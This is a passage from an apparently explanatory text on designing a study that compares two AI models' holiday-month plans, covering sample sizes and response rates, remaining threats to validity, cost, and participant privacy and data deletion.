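If only 60% of participants answer the endorsement survey, the researchers have to recruit 160/0.6, or about 267 people per group. The numbers depend heavily on how big the real difference is:

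| Endorsement of X and Y | Answers needed per group | Recruits needed if 60% reply |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 75% | 86 | 144 |
| 55% and 70% | 160 | 267 |
| 55% and 65% | 373 | 622 |

As in the regret survey, the researchers would still need to pursue a random sample of the people who didn't answer.

This study would also be far too small to show that questions about goals had narrowed Y's lead from 15 points to 7. Each lead comes from only half the participants, and detecting the change would take about 2,200 answers per group. The overall comparison is still fair because equal shares of X's and Y's users answer the goal questions, but it averages over people who answered those questions and people who were not asked them. Researchers who mainly care about ordinary use should get their 160 answers from people who were not asked about their goals and recruit the others in addition.

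### Remaining threats, cost and privacy

Random assignment doesn't control what people do after the conversation. A participant who dislikes X's plan may get a better one from another assistant and then endorse that one. The researchers should ask participants whether they got other help, and compare the plan each participant finally followed with the one X provided.

The endorsement survey can also help participants. A participant who learns from it that her plan clashes with a wedding can fix the problem, and she may then have a better month than an ordinary user would. Researchers could estimate this effect by not surveying a small random group until their month is over. If they noticed a dangerous mistake in one of those plans, though, they would have to warn the person and give up that part of the comparison.

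The exchange may again produce no winner, and the design can't show whether either assistant is better than no assistant. To test that, the researchers would need a third group who plan the month without one, which would raise recruitment from 534 people to about 800. Even then, the results would apply to people willing to join a long study about holidays, and might not apply to someone writing an essay.

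Cost is a serious obstacle. At the $20 an hour that the personalisation study paid participants, two hours from each of 534 people would cost about $21,000. If it takes half an hour to check a plan and write its page of facts, staff would also need to spend 267 hours on this before they interviewed anyone. Several months would pass between the first conversation and the last survey, and the developers might have replaced both assistants by then. A company could run the full study occasionally and use cheaper tests for routine updates, provided it checked whether the cheaper tests gave the same ranking.

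The records would be sensitive as well. A conversation about a free month can reveal illness, debt or a failing marriage, and a follow-up outside the app requires names or contact details that link each transcript to a person. Exchanging plans is also a risk because participants see what others intend to do. Researchers would have to remove identifying details and let people refuse to share their plans, even though those who refuse may differ from the rest.

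Consent at the start may not be enough. In the *Tailored to you* experiment, people revealed more personal details as the days passed, and the number rose fastest with the version that remembered earlier conversations. People who used that version did not rate their conversations as more intimate than other participants did, so they may not have noticed how much more they were revealing. Participants could ask for all their data to be deleted after they learned the study's purpose. Participants in the free-month study should have the same option after the conversation, when they know what they have revealed, and again after the final interview.
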